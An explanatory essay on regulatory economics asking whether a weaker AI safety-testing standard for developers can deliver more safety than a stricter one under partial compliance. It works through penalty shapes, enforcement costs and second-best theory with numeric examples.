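# Can a weaker AI safety standard do better than a stricter one when compliance is partial?

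## What does it mean for one safety standard to beat another?

A safety standard is the minimum level of safety that a rule requires of each developer. AI developers are the companies that train and release AI models, and a rule might require them to test each new model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Analysts usually compare standards by asking what would happen if every developer met them. In practice, some developers may meet a standard only partly or not at all, which is called partial compliance, and the regulator may not know which ones. Economists have studied this problem mostly in pollution control. In a survey of that work, *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, Heyes (2000) warned that a cost-benefit study that assumes full compliance is likely to mislead, particularly where the shortfall is substantial.

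Suppose a regulator oversees ten developers and can score the safety of each from 0 to 100, according to how much pre-release testing it does. The regulator is choosing between a rule that requires a score of 80 and one that requires 50. The required score is the rule's stringency, written *s*. If five developers meet the stricter rule and the other five ignore it and do no testing, the average score is 40. If all ten follow the weaker rule, the average is 50. The stricter rule therefore has lower delivered safety, which is the average score across compliers and violators together.

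### Least harm or greatest net benefit

Delivered safety alone is not enough to determine which rule is better, because testing costs money. Suppose each point of safety prevents $1 million of expected harm, and a developer spends $10 million to meet the modest rule or $25 million to meet the demanding one. Suppose also that violators spend nothing and don't prevent any harm.

| Rule | Developers that comply | Delivered safety | Harm avoided | Compliance cost | Net benefit |
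|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (*s* = 50) | 10 of 10 | 50 | $500m | $100m | $400m |
| Demanding (*s* = 80) | 10 of 10 | 80 | $800m | $250m | $550m |
| Demanding (*s* = 80) | 7 of 10 | 56 | $560m | $175m | $385m |
| Demanding (*s* = 80) | 5 of 10 | 40 | $400m | $125m | $275m |

A regulator who wants the least harm compares the rules in the table only by the harm they avoid. One who wants the greatest net benefit first subtracts the cost of compliance. The demanding rule is better on both criteria when all ten developers comply, and worse on both when five do. When seven comply, it prevents $60 million more harm than the modest rule but has a net benefit $15 million lower, so which rule is better depends on the criterion.

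The break-even compliance rate is the rate at which the stricter rule does as well as the weaker one, and it too depends on the criterion. For least harm, it is 50 divided by 80, or 62.5%. For net benefit, each complier contributes $55 million under the stricter rule and $40 million under the weaker one, so the break-even rate is 40 divided by 55, or about 73%. The least-harm calculation assumes that harm falls in proportion as average safety rises, which would not be true of a catastrophe that a single developer could cause.

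The full-compliance optimum, the standard that would be best if every developer met it exactly, also depends on the criterion. Under net benefit, it is the standard at which one more unit of safety costs as much as the harm it prevents. If only harm counts, it is the strictest standard that developers are able to meet, because the cost of added safety is ignored.

Economists of law enforcement mostly use a version of net benefit. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article that revived the subject, measured the damage from offences as the harm they cause minus the gain to the offenders. This let him ask how many offences a society should permit. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, also counted offenders' gains, but subtracted the cost of enforcement as well as the harm. Some readers will object to counting what a developer saves by breaking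 a safety rule as a social gain. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledged that offenders' gains could be left out. They held that most of their conclusions would still hold, but that more acts would count as undesirable and the best level of sanctions and enforcement would rise.

Enforcement can cost enough to change which standard is best. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, reported an estimate by the economist Mark Cohen for oil spills in American coastal waters. Preventing the release of one more gallon cost $5.50 in 1986 dollars, with the industry bearing $3.98 and extra Coast Guard patrols accounting for the other $1.52. An analyst who left out the patrols would have understated the cost of prevention by more than a quarter and recommended too strict a target. On the net-benefit criterion, there is therefore a case for a standard below the textbook level even where enforcement could make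 every firm comply. People who rank standards by harm alone have no reason to accept that argument, unless the enforcement budget is fixed and could prevent more harm elsewhere.

### Why a developer complies

So far we have assumed the number of compliers, but Becker's article offers a theory of what determines it. He supposed that people commit an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources in other ways. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their basic motives.

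For a firm under a safety rule the theory reduces to a comparison of two sums. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty if caught. A developer that cares only about profit, and is indifferent to risk, complies when

*c*(*s*) ≤ *p* × *F*,

where *c*(*s*) is its cost of meeting a standard of stringency *s*, *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a violation, and *F* is the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell give a worked case. A precaution costs $700, the fine for omitting it is $4,000 and the chance of detection is 25%. The expected penalty is $1,000, so the firm takes the precaution. Had the rule required precautions costing $1,200, the same fine and the same inspectors would have failed to secure them.

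Analysis that assumes full compliance leaves out how a standard's stringency affects compliance. A stricter standard usually costs more to meet, so if the expected penalty stays the same, some developers that would have obeyed the weaker standard will find it cheaper to risk the penalty. Firms do not all stop complying at the same point, because they differ in skill and technology, and hence in cost. In the formula that Heyes uses, the compliance rate is the share of firms whose compliance cost is below the expected penalty. Raising the standard shrinks that share, and how quickly depends on how many firms have costs close to the expected penalty.

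Two developers with identical costs can make opposite choices about the same rule. In the example of the ten developers, every complier pays the same, so the split between compliers and violators would have to come from differences in the penalties they face or expect. ICF's *Enforcement of the Clean Water Act* (1987), a consultancy report for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), pointed out that a firm responds to the chance of punishment it perceives, which may be far from the true one.

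The condition is a simplification, and there is evidence that it understates compliance. ICF's own model set aside a group of firms that comply without any financial incentive. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) starts from the observation that people often comply even though inspections are infrequent. In its laboratory experiment, participants moved between two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines, depending on whether inspectors had previously found them compliant. Their behaviour shifted with the incentives, but less sharply than the theory predicted. This suggests that cost still matters, but that compliance may fall gradually as a standard tightens rather than collapse once the cost exceeds the expected penalty.

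### Ignoring a rule and meeting part of it

Becker's condition, in the form above, treats compliance as a yes-or-no decision, which suits a rule to install a particular device. But most real decisions are matters of degree, as Heyes pointed out in his 1998 survey. His example was a motorist, who chooses how fast to drive, not just whether to speed. Similarly, a developer under a testing rule could run all the required tests, none of them, or only the cheaper half.

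The distinction can reverse the ranking of two standards. If the five violators out of ten under the demanding rule each score 30 instead of zero, delivered safety is the average of five scores of 80 and five of 30, which is 55. The compliance rate is still 50%, but the demanding rule now beats the modest one on harm.

The overall size of the penalty affects whether a developer violates a standard at all. How far a violator falls short depends on how fast the expected penalty grows with the shortfall, because it will add safety until one more unit costs as much as it saves in expected penalties. A lump-sum penalty is the same for small and large violations, so it gives a violator no reason to close only part of the gap. A graduated penalty, which grows with the shortfall, does give it a reason. Economists call this the principle of marginal deterrence, and it underlies the best-known demonstration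 that a weaker standard can produce more safety, by Viscusi and Zeckhauser in 1979.

Figures for American air pollution suggest how far a count of violators can stray from the size of their violations. Heyes's survey of 2000 cites an early White House study in which 65% of industrial sources were in violation, but were so only 11% of the time, with excess emissions equal to 10% of the standards. A regulator who knew only the first number would have thought the rule close to useless. (The numbers reached Heyes at second hand, and his 1998 survey credits the 65% to a different government body, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement.)

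### Recorded and true compliance

In all these calculations, the compliance rate is the share of developers that actually meet the standard, which may differ from the share officially recorded as compliant. Regulators seldom know the true share. According to Heyes, agencies almost always record a firm as compliant by default, unless inspectors have established a violation. An agency that cuts its inspections will therefore find fewer violations, and its published compliance rate will probably rise. Heyes advised against taking "published compliance figures too seriously".

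He supported it with a figure that both his surveys attribute to a 1979 study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress: only 3% of the sources officially classed as compliant with air pollution limits actually were. The figure calls for caution, because nothing supports it in the published summary of GAO's *Improvements Needed in Controlling Major Air Pollution Sources* (1979), which covers the same subject and may well be the study he had in mind. According to that summary, the EPA's own monitoring showed that 22% of the sources the states classed as compliant were not.

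Even the milder figure of 22% can affect the choice of standard. Suppose official records list nine of the ten developers as meeting the demanding rule, but 22% of such listings are wrong. The true compliance rate is then about 70%. The recorded rate of 90% is well above both break-even rates in the example, but the true rate is above only the one for least harm and falls below the one for net benefit. If the 3% figure applied instead, true compliance would be below 3% and the demanding rule would have almost no effect.

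The same GAO summary explains why compliance records can be wrong. A source's status was usually based on unverified information that the source itself had submitted, rather than on-site tests or inspections. When the EPA measured progress, it also counted sources that were only scheduled to comply later. The detection method also matters, since GAO's *Air Pollution* (1990) found that emission monitors were ten times as likely as on-site inspections to detect violations. An agency that relied on inspections and one that relied on monitors could report very different compliance rates for the same factories.

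### The theory of the second best

A regulator who suspects violations may not do best by getting as close as possible to what would be optimal under full compliance. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general reason for this in 1956 with their theory of the second best. An optimum normally requires several conditions to hold together, and they showed that when one fails, the others need not remain desirable. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a critical essay, states that, as a result, when two or more conditions fail, fixing one of them may not help and breaking another might improve the outcome.

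The net-benefit criterion sets two conditions for a safety standard: its stringency is set where the last unit of safety is just worth its cost, and every developer complies. If some developers don't comply, the argument for that stringency no longer holds, because it is based on the costs and benefits of a level of safety that those developers will not provide. In the table, three violators out of ten are enough to turn the demanding rule from the better of the two on net benefit into the worse.

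The theory does not determine whether the standard should then be stricter or weaker. The weaker rule did better in the example because violators did nothing at all. Suppose instead that every developer does half of what a rule requires. A standard of 50 then delivers 25, a standard of 80 delivers 40, and a regulator who wanted a delivered score of 50 would have to set the standard at 100. In this case, violation is a reason for a stricter standard. As Lipsey (2012) summarised the original result in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on the context.

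Economists disagree about what to do when the context is unclear. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the full optimum nor the second-best one is achievable, it is best under quite general conditions to keep satisfying the ideal conditions one at a time. Applied to safety standards, his view would favour leaving the standard at its full-compliance optimum. Lipsey rejected Ng's view. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), he had already criticised general rules for piecemeal improvement because they often come from models with false assumptions and only a few of the distortions present in a real economy. Ng's advice is a reasonable default for a regulator with no idea whether violations call for a higher or lower standard. It is much weaker when the regulator knows even roughly how violators behave, such as whether they skip the tests altogether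 or do half of them.

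## How can a weaker standard produce more safety?

A weaker standard can produce more safety if developers that break a strict one take no safety measures. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser made this case in a 1979 article, "Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement". In their model, the regulator cannot afford to make every firm comply, and violators face a lump-sum penalty. *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989) reports that they advised such a regulator to choose, "in most circumstances", a less stringent standard than it would if it could secure full compliance. Jones objected that this advice depends on the shape of the penalty.

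Tightening a standard makes the firms that still comply safer, but it leads others to violate it. According to Heyes's (1993) summary of the 1979 result in *Three Essays on the Theory and Practice of Environmental Standard-Setting*, once a pollution limit is tighter than a critical point, tightening it further causes firms to switch from complying to violating.

Suppose each safety test costs a developer $1 million, and the developer's expected penalty is $6 million whether it skips one required test or all of them. If the rule requires five tests, complying costs $5 million, so the developer runs all five. If the rule requires eight, complying costs $8 million, so the developer risks the penalty instead. It then runs no tests, because running only some of them would not reduce the penalty. Raising the requirement from five tests to eight therefore reduces the number this developer runs from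 five to zero.

### Gains from compliers and losses from defectors

Whether total safety rises or falls depends on how many developers defect and how much safety each one stops providing. Let *G*(*s*) be the share of developers that comply with a standard of stringency *s*, and let *b* be the safety that each violator provides. Delivered safety is then

*s* × *G*(*s*) + *b* × (1 − *G*(*s*)) = *b* + (*s* − *b*) × *G*(*s*).

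The right-hand side treats *b* as a floor that every developer provides, with compliers adding *s* − *b* on top. Differentiating it with respect to *s* gives the effect of a small increase in stringency. Delivered safety rises only while

*G*(*s*) + (*s* − *b*) × *G*′(*s*) > 0.

Here *G*(*s*) is the gain from compliers, who each provide one more unit of safety when the standard rises by one unit. *G*′(*s*) is the rate at which the compliance rate changes as the standard tightens, and it is negative when developers defect. The loss is *G*′(*s*) multiplied by *s* − *b*, the safety that each defector stops providing.

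For example, suppose 90 of 100 developers meet a standard of 50 and violators score 10. The regulator raises the standard to 51. If two developers stop complying, they lose 40 points each while the other 88 gain one point each, for a net gain of eight points. If three stop complying, the gain is 87 points and the loss is 120, so the total score is lower than it was under the weaker standard.

When violators do nothing, *b* is zero, and a 1% increase in the standard raises delivered safety only if fewer than 1% of the compliers stop complying because of it. Each defection also removes more safety as the standard rises, from 20 points at a standard of 20 to 80 points at a standard of 80.

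A regulator who wants the greatest net benefit also counts what developers spend on safety. A stricter standard raises that spending for developers that comply and lowers it for those that defect. A developer on the verge of defecting has a compliance cost equal to its expected penalty. When it defects, society loses the safety it provided but saves that cost. Defections therefore count for less than they would if the regulator wanted only the least harm, but so do the compliers' safety gains.

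### A worked example

Suppose meeting a standard *s* costs a developer θ*s*², where θ measures how expensive safety is for that developer. θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a large population of developers. Each unit of delivered safety is worth 1, and violators provide none. Fines are transfers from developers to the state, so they don't count as a social cost.

If every developer complied, the average cost would be *s*²/2 and the net benefit per developer would be *s* − *s*²/2. The net benefit is greatest at *s* = 1, the full-compliance optimum, where it equals 0.5.

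Now suppose the expected penalty is 0.25 for any violation, large or small. A developer complies if θ*s*² is no more than 0.25. Even the developer with the highest costs, θ = 1, will meet a standard of 0.5. For stricter standards, the compliance rate is 0.25/*s*², which falls quickly as the standard rises.

| Standard | Compliance rate | Delivered safety | Compliance cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
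| 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 44% | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Under the standard that would be best if everyone complied, only a quarter of developers comply and the net benefit is about 0.22. Halving that standard to 0.5 leads every developer to comply, doubles the safety delivered and raises the net benefit to 0.375.

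When the standard is above 0.5, compliance is inversely proportional to its square, so making the standard 1% stricter loses about 2% of the compliers, twice what the condition for delivered safety allows. The net benefit also falls. Raising the standard from 0.5 to 0.51 gains about 0.005 from the developers that still comply, after subtracting their extra costs. But about 4% of developers defect, and each defection loses 0.5 of safety while saving 0.25 in costs, so defections reduce the net benefit by about 0.01.

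Weakening the standard recovers only part of the net benefit lost to poor enforcement. Partial compliance at *s* = 1 lowers the net benefit from 0.5 to about 0.22, and moving to *s* = 0.5 recovers a little over half of that loss. The standard can also be too weak. A standard of 0.25 that every developer meets delivers exactly as much safety, at the same cost, as a standard of 1 that three-quarters of developers ignore. The best standard in this example is the strictest one that every developer will meet.

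### Why not raise the penalty?

A regulator could also respond to violations by increasing the penalty. In the example, an expected penalty of 0.64 would make every developer meet a standard of 0.8, for a net benefit of 0.48. An expected penalty of 1 would achieve the full-compliance optimum, but that is four times the original. The case for a weaker standard therefore depends on how hard it is to strengthen enforcement.

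In his 2000 survey, Heyes listed several such obstacles. The law may cap fines, and where it does not, practical or political concerns may limit them, because severe penalties that officials rarely impose can look arbitrary. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. Large companies can exploit this by moving their riskiest activities into a subsidiary with few assets, and Heyes cited evidence that this practice was significant in the United States. An AI developer with large revenues would be more likely than a start-up to be able to pay a large fine, but a legal cap could limit the fines for both.

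When penalties are fixed, the regulator can adjust the standard instead. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* is a theoretical study of how legal standards affect both the people who must take care and the officials who look for violations. It finds that setting the standard can substitute for setting the fine in this case, and that the largest possible fine may reduce welfare when the standard is set optimally. In the example, the best standard is the square root of the expected penalty, for any expected penalty up to 1. A regulator who gains the power to impose heavier fines should therefore tighten the standard too.

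The example also makes strict standards look better than they are, because it assumes that punishing violators costs nothing. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, criticised the 1979 article and similar models for treating penalties as independent of what the regulator does. In practice, an agency has to spend money to establish a violation and then to negotiate or litigate a fine. At *s* = 1, three-quarters of developers violate the standard, and they pay an average of 0.25 each in fines. If collecting every dollar of fines costs the state 20 cents, the net benefit falls from about 0.22 to 0.18. At *s* = 0.5, no developers violate the standard, so the state avoids this cost.

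Enforcement costs can justify a weaker standard even when no firm violates it, as the oil-spill estimate suggested. Arguedas (2008), in *Pollution Standard Setting Under Costly Monitoring and Sanctioning*, showed this in a formal model where, among policies that firms obey, the best pollution limit is laxer than the one that minimises the combined cost of pollution and its prevention.

A regulator may also make compliance cheaper without lowering the required level of safety. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) models drug companies using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. In its simulations, compliance eventually collapses when oversight raises the cost of complying faster than it raises the incentive to comply. The added cost comes from bureaucratic friction, which suggests that paperwork may cause some of the defections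 attributed to strict standards. If simpler procedures halved every developer's costs in the worked example, the strictest standard that all of them would meet would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71.

### Violators that provide some safety

Even under a fixed penalty, violators may have other reasons to comply partially. *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement* (Keeler, 1990) calls the fixed penalty in the 1979 model "troublesome" because firms seldom disregard pollution standards completely where regulators try at all to enforce them. An AI developer that violates a testing rule might still run some of the tests to avoid releasing an embarrassing product.

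In the worked example, 25% of developers comply at *s* = 1. If violators provide *b* instead of nothing, and the compliance rate stays the same, delivered safety is 0.25 + 0.75*b*. If *b* is more than a third of what the stricter standard requires, this exceeds the 0.5 that the weaker standard delivers, and a regulator who cares only about harm should prefer the stricter one. The true threshold is slightly lower, because developers that would provide some safety anyway gain less by violating, so more of them would comply.

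Keeler also repeated Jones's point that even if the fine is fixed, the chance of detection probably rises with the size of the violation. A regulator is more likely to notice that a developer has run no tests than that it has skipped one. If so, the expected penalty rises with the violation even though the fine does not, and violators have some reason to limit how far they fall short. The schedule of fines alone therefore can't show whether the lump-sum model applies.

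A strict rule can also push violators into something more dangerous than what they did before. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, warned that a stricter regulation can increase pollution when non-compliance is rampant. He cited an estimate by the economist Hilary Sigman that banning legal disposal of used oil, and requiring people to reuse or recycle it instead, would significantly increase illegal dumping, which is more hazardous than legal disposal. In the formula, *b* is then negative if we measure safety from the level that legal disposal provided. Each defection loses more safety than *s*, so the case for the weaker standard is stronger than in the worked example.

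### Clustered compliance costs

The example also assumes that developers' costs are spread evenly, so some developers won't comply with any standard above 0.5. Suppose instead that every developer has the same cost, θ = 0.5. The average cost is unchanged and the full-compliance optimum is still 1. With an expected penalty of 0.25, all developers comply with any standard up to about 0.71, and none comply above it.

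Tightening the standard from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore causes no developer to defect, and it raises the net benefit from 0.375 to about 0.46. But tightening it further, to 0.72, reduces delivered safety to zero. The best standard is still below the full-compliance optimum, but it is much stricter than when costs varied, and overshooting it does much more harm. Real costs would probably differ at least a little. If θ ranged evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the first developers would defect at a standard of about 0.65 and the last at about 0.79.

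A regulator in this position could learn little from past compliance. If everyone met a standard of 0.5 and then one of 0.6, the regulator could not tell from that record that compliance was about to collapse. It would need to know how much compliance costs developers and what penalty they expect for not complying.

The advice to relax the standard has an exception when costs fall into two clusters. Suppose half of developers have low costs (θ = 0.1) and half have high costs (θ = 0.9). The average is again 0.5, so the best standard under full compliance is still 1, with a net benefit of 0.5. With an expected penalty of 0.25, high-cost developers comply only up to a standard of about 0.53, while low-cost developers comply up to about 1.58.

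| Standard | Who complies | Delivered safety | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | Everyone | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Low-cost half | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1.58 | Low-cost half | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Just above 0.53, delivered safety drops by half because the high-cost developers stop complying. It then rises again as the standard tightens, because the low-cost developers all keep complying and become safer. The best standard is about 1.58, which is stricter than the full-compliance optimum, even though the penalty is lump-sum and violators do nothing. A regulator who started at 0.53 could not have found this standard using the condition for delivered safety, which covers only small changes, and would have had to compare standards that are far apart.

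The stricter standard does so well here because the developers that violate it are those for which safety is most expensive. Making a high-cost developer meet the standard of 1.58 would cost 2.25 and produce only 1.58 in benefits, so on the net-benefit criterion society is better off if it does not comply. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* applies the same reasoning to health, safety and environmental rules. Firms decide whether to comply by comparing their own costs with the expected penalty, so an enforcement policy designed to maximise social welfare could leave the high-cost firms out. This weakens the criticism that uniform standards are inefficient because they require every firm to comply, whatever the cost. However, the paper argues that enforcement agencies are likely to give more weight to the benefits of compliance than to its costs, and so will pursue some firms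 that are better left alone. One remedy it proposes is for the legislature to limit the agency's budget.

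## When does partial compliance call for a stricter standard instead?

Partial compliance can justify a stricter standard if the penalty rises steeply enough with the size of the violation. Developers that fall short then still provide some safety, and they provide more when the regulator tightens the standard. Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised relaxing the standard, but they assumed a lump-sum penalty. Jones used the possibility of rising penalties to argue against their advice. She reviewed American inspection and penalty policies and found many kinds of expected penalty that varied with the violation. To her, the policies in then-recent environmental statutes suggested that an agency with too few enforcement resources should compensate by setting stricter standards.

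### How violators respond to a tighter standard

A violator adds safety until the next unit would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. That saving is called the marginal penalty. In *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes* (1978), the economist Jon Harford found that the shape of the expected penalty determines whether a firm responds to a tighter standard by polluting less or more.

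Suppose a developer is 10 points short of a standard. It has stopped there because the next point of safety would cost $2 million and reduce its expected penalty by the same amount. The regulator then raises the standard by 10 points, leaving the developer 20 points short. If the marginal penalty for a shortfall of 20 points is $3 million, another point of safety saves more than it costs, so the developer improves safety. If the marginal penalty is still $2 million, the developer changes nothing. If it has fallen to $1 million, the developer is spending $2 million on a point of safety that saves only $1 million, so it cuts back.

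In general, let *c*(*x*) be the cost of providing safety *x*, and *F*(*s* − *x*) the expected penalty for the shortfall. A violator chooses *x* so that *c*′(*x*) = *F*′(*s* − *x*). Differentiating this condition gives the violator's response to a small increase in the standard:

d*x*/d*s* = *F*″ / (*c*″ + *F*″).

*F*″ is the rate at which the marginal penalty changes as the shortfall grows, and *c*″ is the rate at which extra safety becomes more expensive. The denominator is positive whenever the developer has chosen its cheapest option, so the response has the same sign as *F*″. Violators provide more safety if the marginal penalty rises with the shortfall, the same amount if it stays constant, and less if it falls.

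If the marginal penalty rises with the shortfall and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last, a tighter standard makes violators safer, but by less than the increase in the standard. Their shortfalls therefore grow, and a regulator who looked only at the average violation would think the tighter standard had made things worse.

### The worked example with a graduated penalty

In the earlier example, developers have costs of θ*s*², with θ spread evenly from 0 to 1, and any violation carries an expected penalty of 0.25. Now replace that penalty with one equal to (*s* − *x*)², where *x* is the safety the developer delivers. Doubling the shortfall then quadruples the expected penalty. A developer minimises the sum of its safety costs and expected penalty, θ*x*² + (*s* − *x*)², by choosing

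*x* = *s*/(1 + θ).

A developer for which safety costs almost nothing nearly meets the standard, while one with the highest costs provides half of what it requires. Every developer provides more safety as *s* rises. Averaged over all developers, delivered safety is about 0.69*s* and the cost is about 0.19*s*².

| Standard | Delivered safety, lump-sum penalty | Net benefit, lump-sum penalty | Delivered safety, graduated penalty | Net benefit, graduated penalty |
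|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.79 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.73 | 0.53 |

A standard of 0.5 delivers twice as much safety as a standard of 1 under the lump-sum penalty, but half as much under the graduated penalty. Under the graduated penalty, the standard with the highest net benefit is about 1.79, well above the full-compliance optimum of 1. A regulator who cares only about harm would set an even stricter standard, since delivered safety keeps rising with the standard.

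The net benefit of 0.62 is higher than the 0.5 from full compliance with the best uniform standard. A uniform standard requires every developer to provide the same level of safety, whatever its costs. The graduated penalty leads developers with low costs to provide more safety than those with high costs, so the same total amount of safety costs less.

Under the graduated penalty, a very small shortfall adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, so every developer whose safety costs anything falls slightly short. The compliance rate is therefore close to zero at all of these standards, including 0.5 and 1.79, and can't be used to tell which standard is better. A regulator who relaxed the standard because hardly anyone complied would reduce safety.

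The example so far assumes that collecting fines costs nothing. If the state spends 20 cents to collect each dollar of fines, the best standard falls from 1.79 to about 1.61 and its net benefit falls from 0.62 to 0.56. This standard is still stricter than the full-compliance optimum.

A regulator can also get more safety from violators by subsidising safety, without changing the standard or the penalty. Harford found that subsidising the cost of pollution control can reduce both violations and waste. In the example, if the state paid half of every developer's safety costs, delivered safety at a standard of 1 would rise from 0.69 to about 0.81.

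### Penalties in proportion to the violation

If the expected penalty is proportional to the shortfall, the marginal penalty is constant, so the standard doesn't affect how much safety violators provide. Suppose each unit of shortfall adds 1 to the expected penalty, the same as the value of a unit of safety in the example. A developer with θ = 0.8 will provide 0.625 units of safety under any standard above that level, because beyond that point another unit would cost more than 1. Raising the standard only increases its fines.

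The standard still affects compliers. Half of developers meet a standard of 1, and only a quarter meet a standard of 2. But developers that meet the first and not the second still raise their safety above 1, stopping where further safety costs more than the penalty it avoids. Delivered safety therefore rises from about 0.85 to 1.19 even though fewer developers comply. Under a lump-sum penalty, a developer that gave up on the standard provided no safety, but here no developer has a reason to do that.

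### The shape of real penalties

Jones's advice depends on whether real penalties rise quickly enough with the violation, and the evidence on that is mixed. Keeler pointed out that under several American environmental laws, including the Clean Air Act, a major part of the EPA's fines is the amount the firm gained by not complying. This part grows more slowly as the violation gets larger, because the first unit of shortfall saves the firm the most expensive unit of pollution control and later units save it less. The marginal penalty therefore falls, and in that case a tighter standard leads violators to pollute more.

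A fine that only takes back the gain is also a weak deterrent on its own. A developer that saves $10 million by running no tests, and has a 50% chance of having to pay it back, comes out $5 million ahead on average. Unless detection is certain or the fine has other components, the developer does best by providing no safety at all, whatever the standard.

American fines usually depend on more than the seriousness of the violation. Arguedas's *To Comply or Not To Comply?* (2008), which supported more lenient pollution limits when enforcement is costly, reports that fines under the Clean Water Act combine a part based on seriousness with a part based on other matters, such as the firm's illegal profits. The second part ranged from nearly 3% to almost 84% of the total in the cases she cites from an EPA directive, so fines under a single law can depend almost entirely on seriousness or mostly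 on other matters.

A stricter standard can still be better when the penalty has both a fixed and a graduated part. If a fixed amount of 0.1 is added to the graduated penalty in the worked example, even the smallest violation carries an expected penalty. About 37% of developers then meet a standard of 1 exactly, and about 19% meet a standard of 1.79. Developers that meet the lower standard but not the stricter one each provide at least 1.3 units of safety under the stricter standard, up from 1.

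### Lenient limits that firms obey and strict limits that they break

So far the enforcement effort has been fixed, but Arguedas let the regulator choose both the standard and the probability of inspection. She asked whether it is better to set a lenient standard that the firm obeys or a strict one that it breaks. Her standard is a limit on pollution, so a lower number is stricter.

In her model, a single firm emits pollution *e* and can reduce it at a cost *c*(*e*), which is higher the less it pollutes. The regulator sets a limit *s* and inspects with probability *p*, at a cost of *m* per inspection. If an inspector finds the firm over the limit, it pays a fixed amount *F*₀ plus an amount *f*(*e* − *s*) that grows with the excess. The firm chooses the level of pollution that minimises

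*c*(*e*) + *p* × [*F*₀ + *f*(*e* − *s*)],

without the penalty if it obeys. Each dollar of fines also costs society *t* to collect. The first-best level of pollution is the one that minimises the firm's costs plus the damage from pollution, ignoring the cost of enforcement.

If there is no fixed fine, the firm obeys when exceeding the limit by a tiny amount would save it less than the expected fine for doing so. This gives a threshold probability of inspection,

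*p*(*s*) = −*c*′(*s*)/*f*′(0),

where −*c*′(*s*) is the saving from the first unit of excess pollution and *f*′(0) is the fine for it. If the firm would save $1 million and the fine would be $4 million, the regulator must inspect at least a quarter of the time. With a fixed fine, the firm instead compares its total cost of obeying with its total cost under the best violation available to it. Either way, a stricter limit saves the violator more and so requires more inspections.

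The best limit that the firm obeys is therefore more lenient than the first-best level. Relaxing the limit slightly from that level causes extra damage almost exactly equal to what the firm saves, but it also lets the regulator carry out fewer inspections, so society gains on balance.

A stricter limit can do better when the firm breaks the limit and the fine rises at an increasing rate with the size of the violation. Tightening the limit makes the same level of pollution a bigger violation, with a higher marginal fine, so the regulator can inspect less often without the firm polluting more. If collecting fines costs nothing, the regulator should tighten the limit all the way to zero. If fines are costly to collect, it should stop earlier, but the limit can still be stricter than the first-best level.

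Whether the regulator should start down this path depends on a comparison of two costs. From a limit that the firm just obeys, tightening it slightly saves on inspections but creates a violation, so the regulator has to start collecting fines. The best policy is one that the firm obeys if

(*m* + *t* × *F*₀) × *f*″(0)/*f*′(0) ≤ *t* × *f*′(0).

The left-hand side is the saving from fewer inspections, which also means imposing the fixed fine less often. The right-hand side is the cost of collecting fines for the new violation. Both sides omit a common factor of *p*. Cheap inspections and fines that are expensive to collect favour a limit that is obeyed. So does a fine that rises steeply from the first unit of excess, at a nearly constant rate. If the fine is exactly proportional to the excess, *f*″(0) is zero and the condition always holds.

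Arguedas gives an example in which the fine equals the square of the excess over the limit, and each inspection costs 1, as does collecting each unit of fines. The firm would emit 2 units of pollution without regulation, and the first-best level is 1. The best policy is a limit of 0.5, half the first-best level, with a 25% chance of inspection. The firm responds by emitting 1.5, which is 50% above the first-best level.

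### Choosing the fine as well as the standard

A strict limit that the firm breaks is the best policy in this example only because the regulator cannot change the fine. Arguedas showed that a regulator who can also choose the fine can always do better with a limit that the firm obeys. The regulator relaxes the limit to whatever the firm was already emitting, and replaces the rising fine with a constant charge per unit, equal to the marginal fine the firm faced before. The firm's incentive to reduce pollution is unchanged, so it emits the same amount but now complies. Damage, pollution control and inspections cost the same, and the state no longer has to collect fines.

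In her example, this means a limit of 1.5 and a fine of 2 per unit of excess. With that fine, the best limit that the firm will obey is 1.25.

| Policy | Limit | Actual pollution | Chance of inspection | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | None | 2 | 0% | 2.00 |
| Strict limit, squared fine | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 1.75 |
| Same pollution, constant charge | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 1.50 |
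| Best obeyed limit, constant charge | 1.25 | 1.25 | 37.5% | 1.44 |

The total cost includes pollution damage, pollution control, inspections and collecting fines. The most lenient limit in the table leads to the same amount of pollution as the strictest, and the saving of 0.25 comes entirely from not collecting fines. The constant charge doesn't require harsher punishment overall either. If caught, a firm that made no effort would pay 2.25 under the squared fine and 1 under the limit of 1.5.

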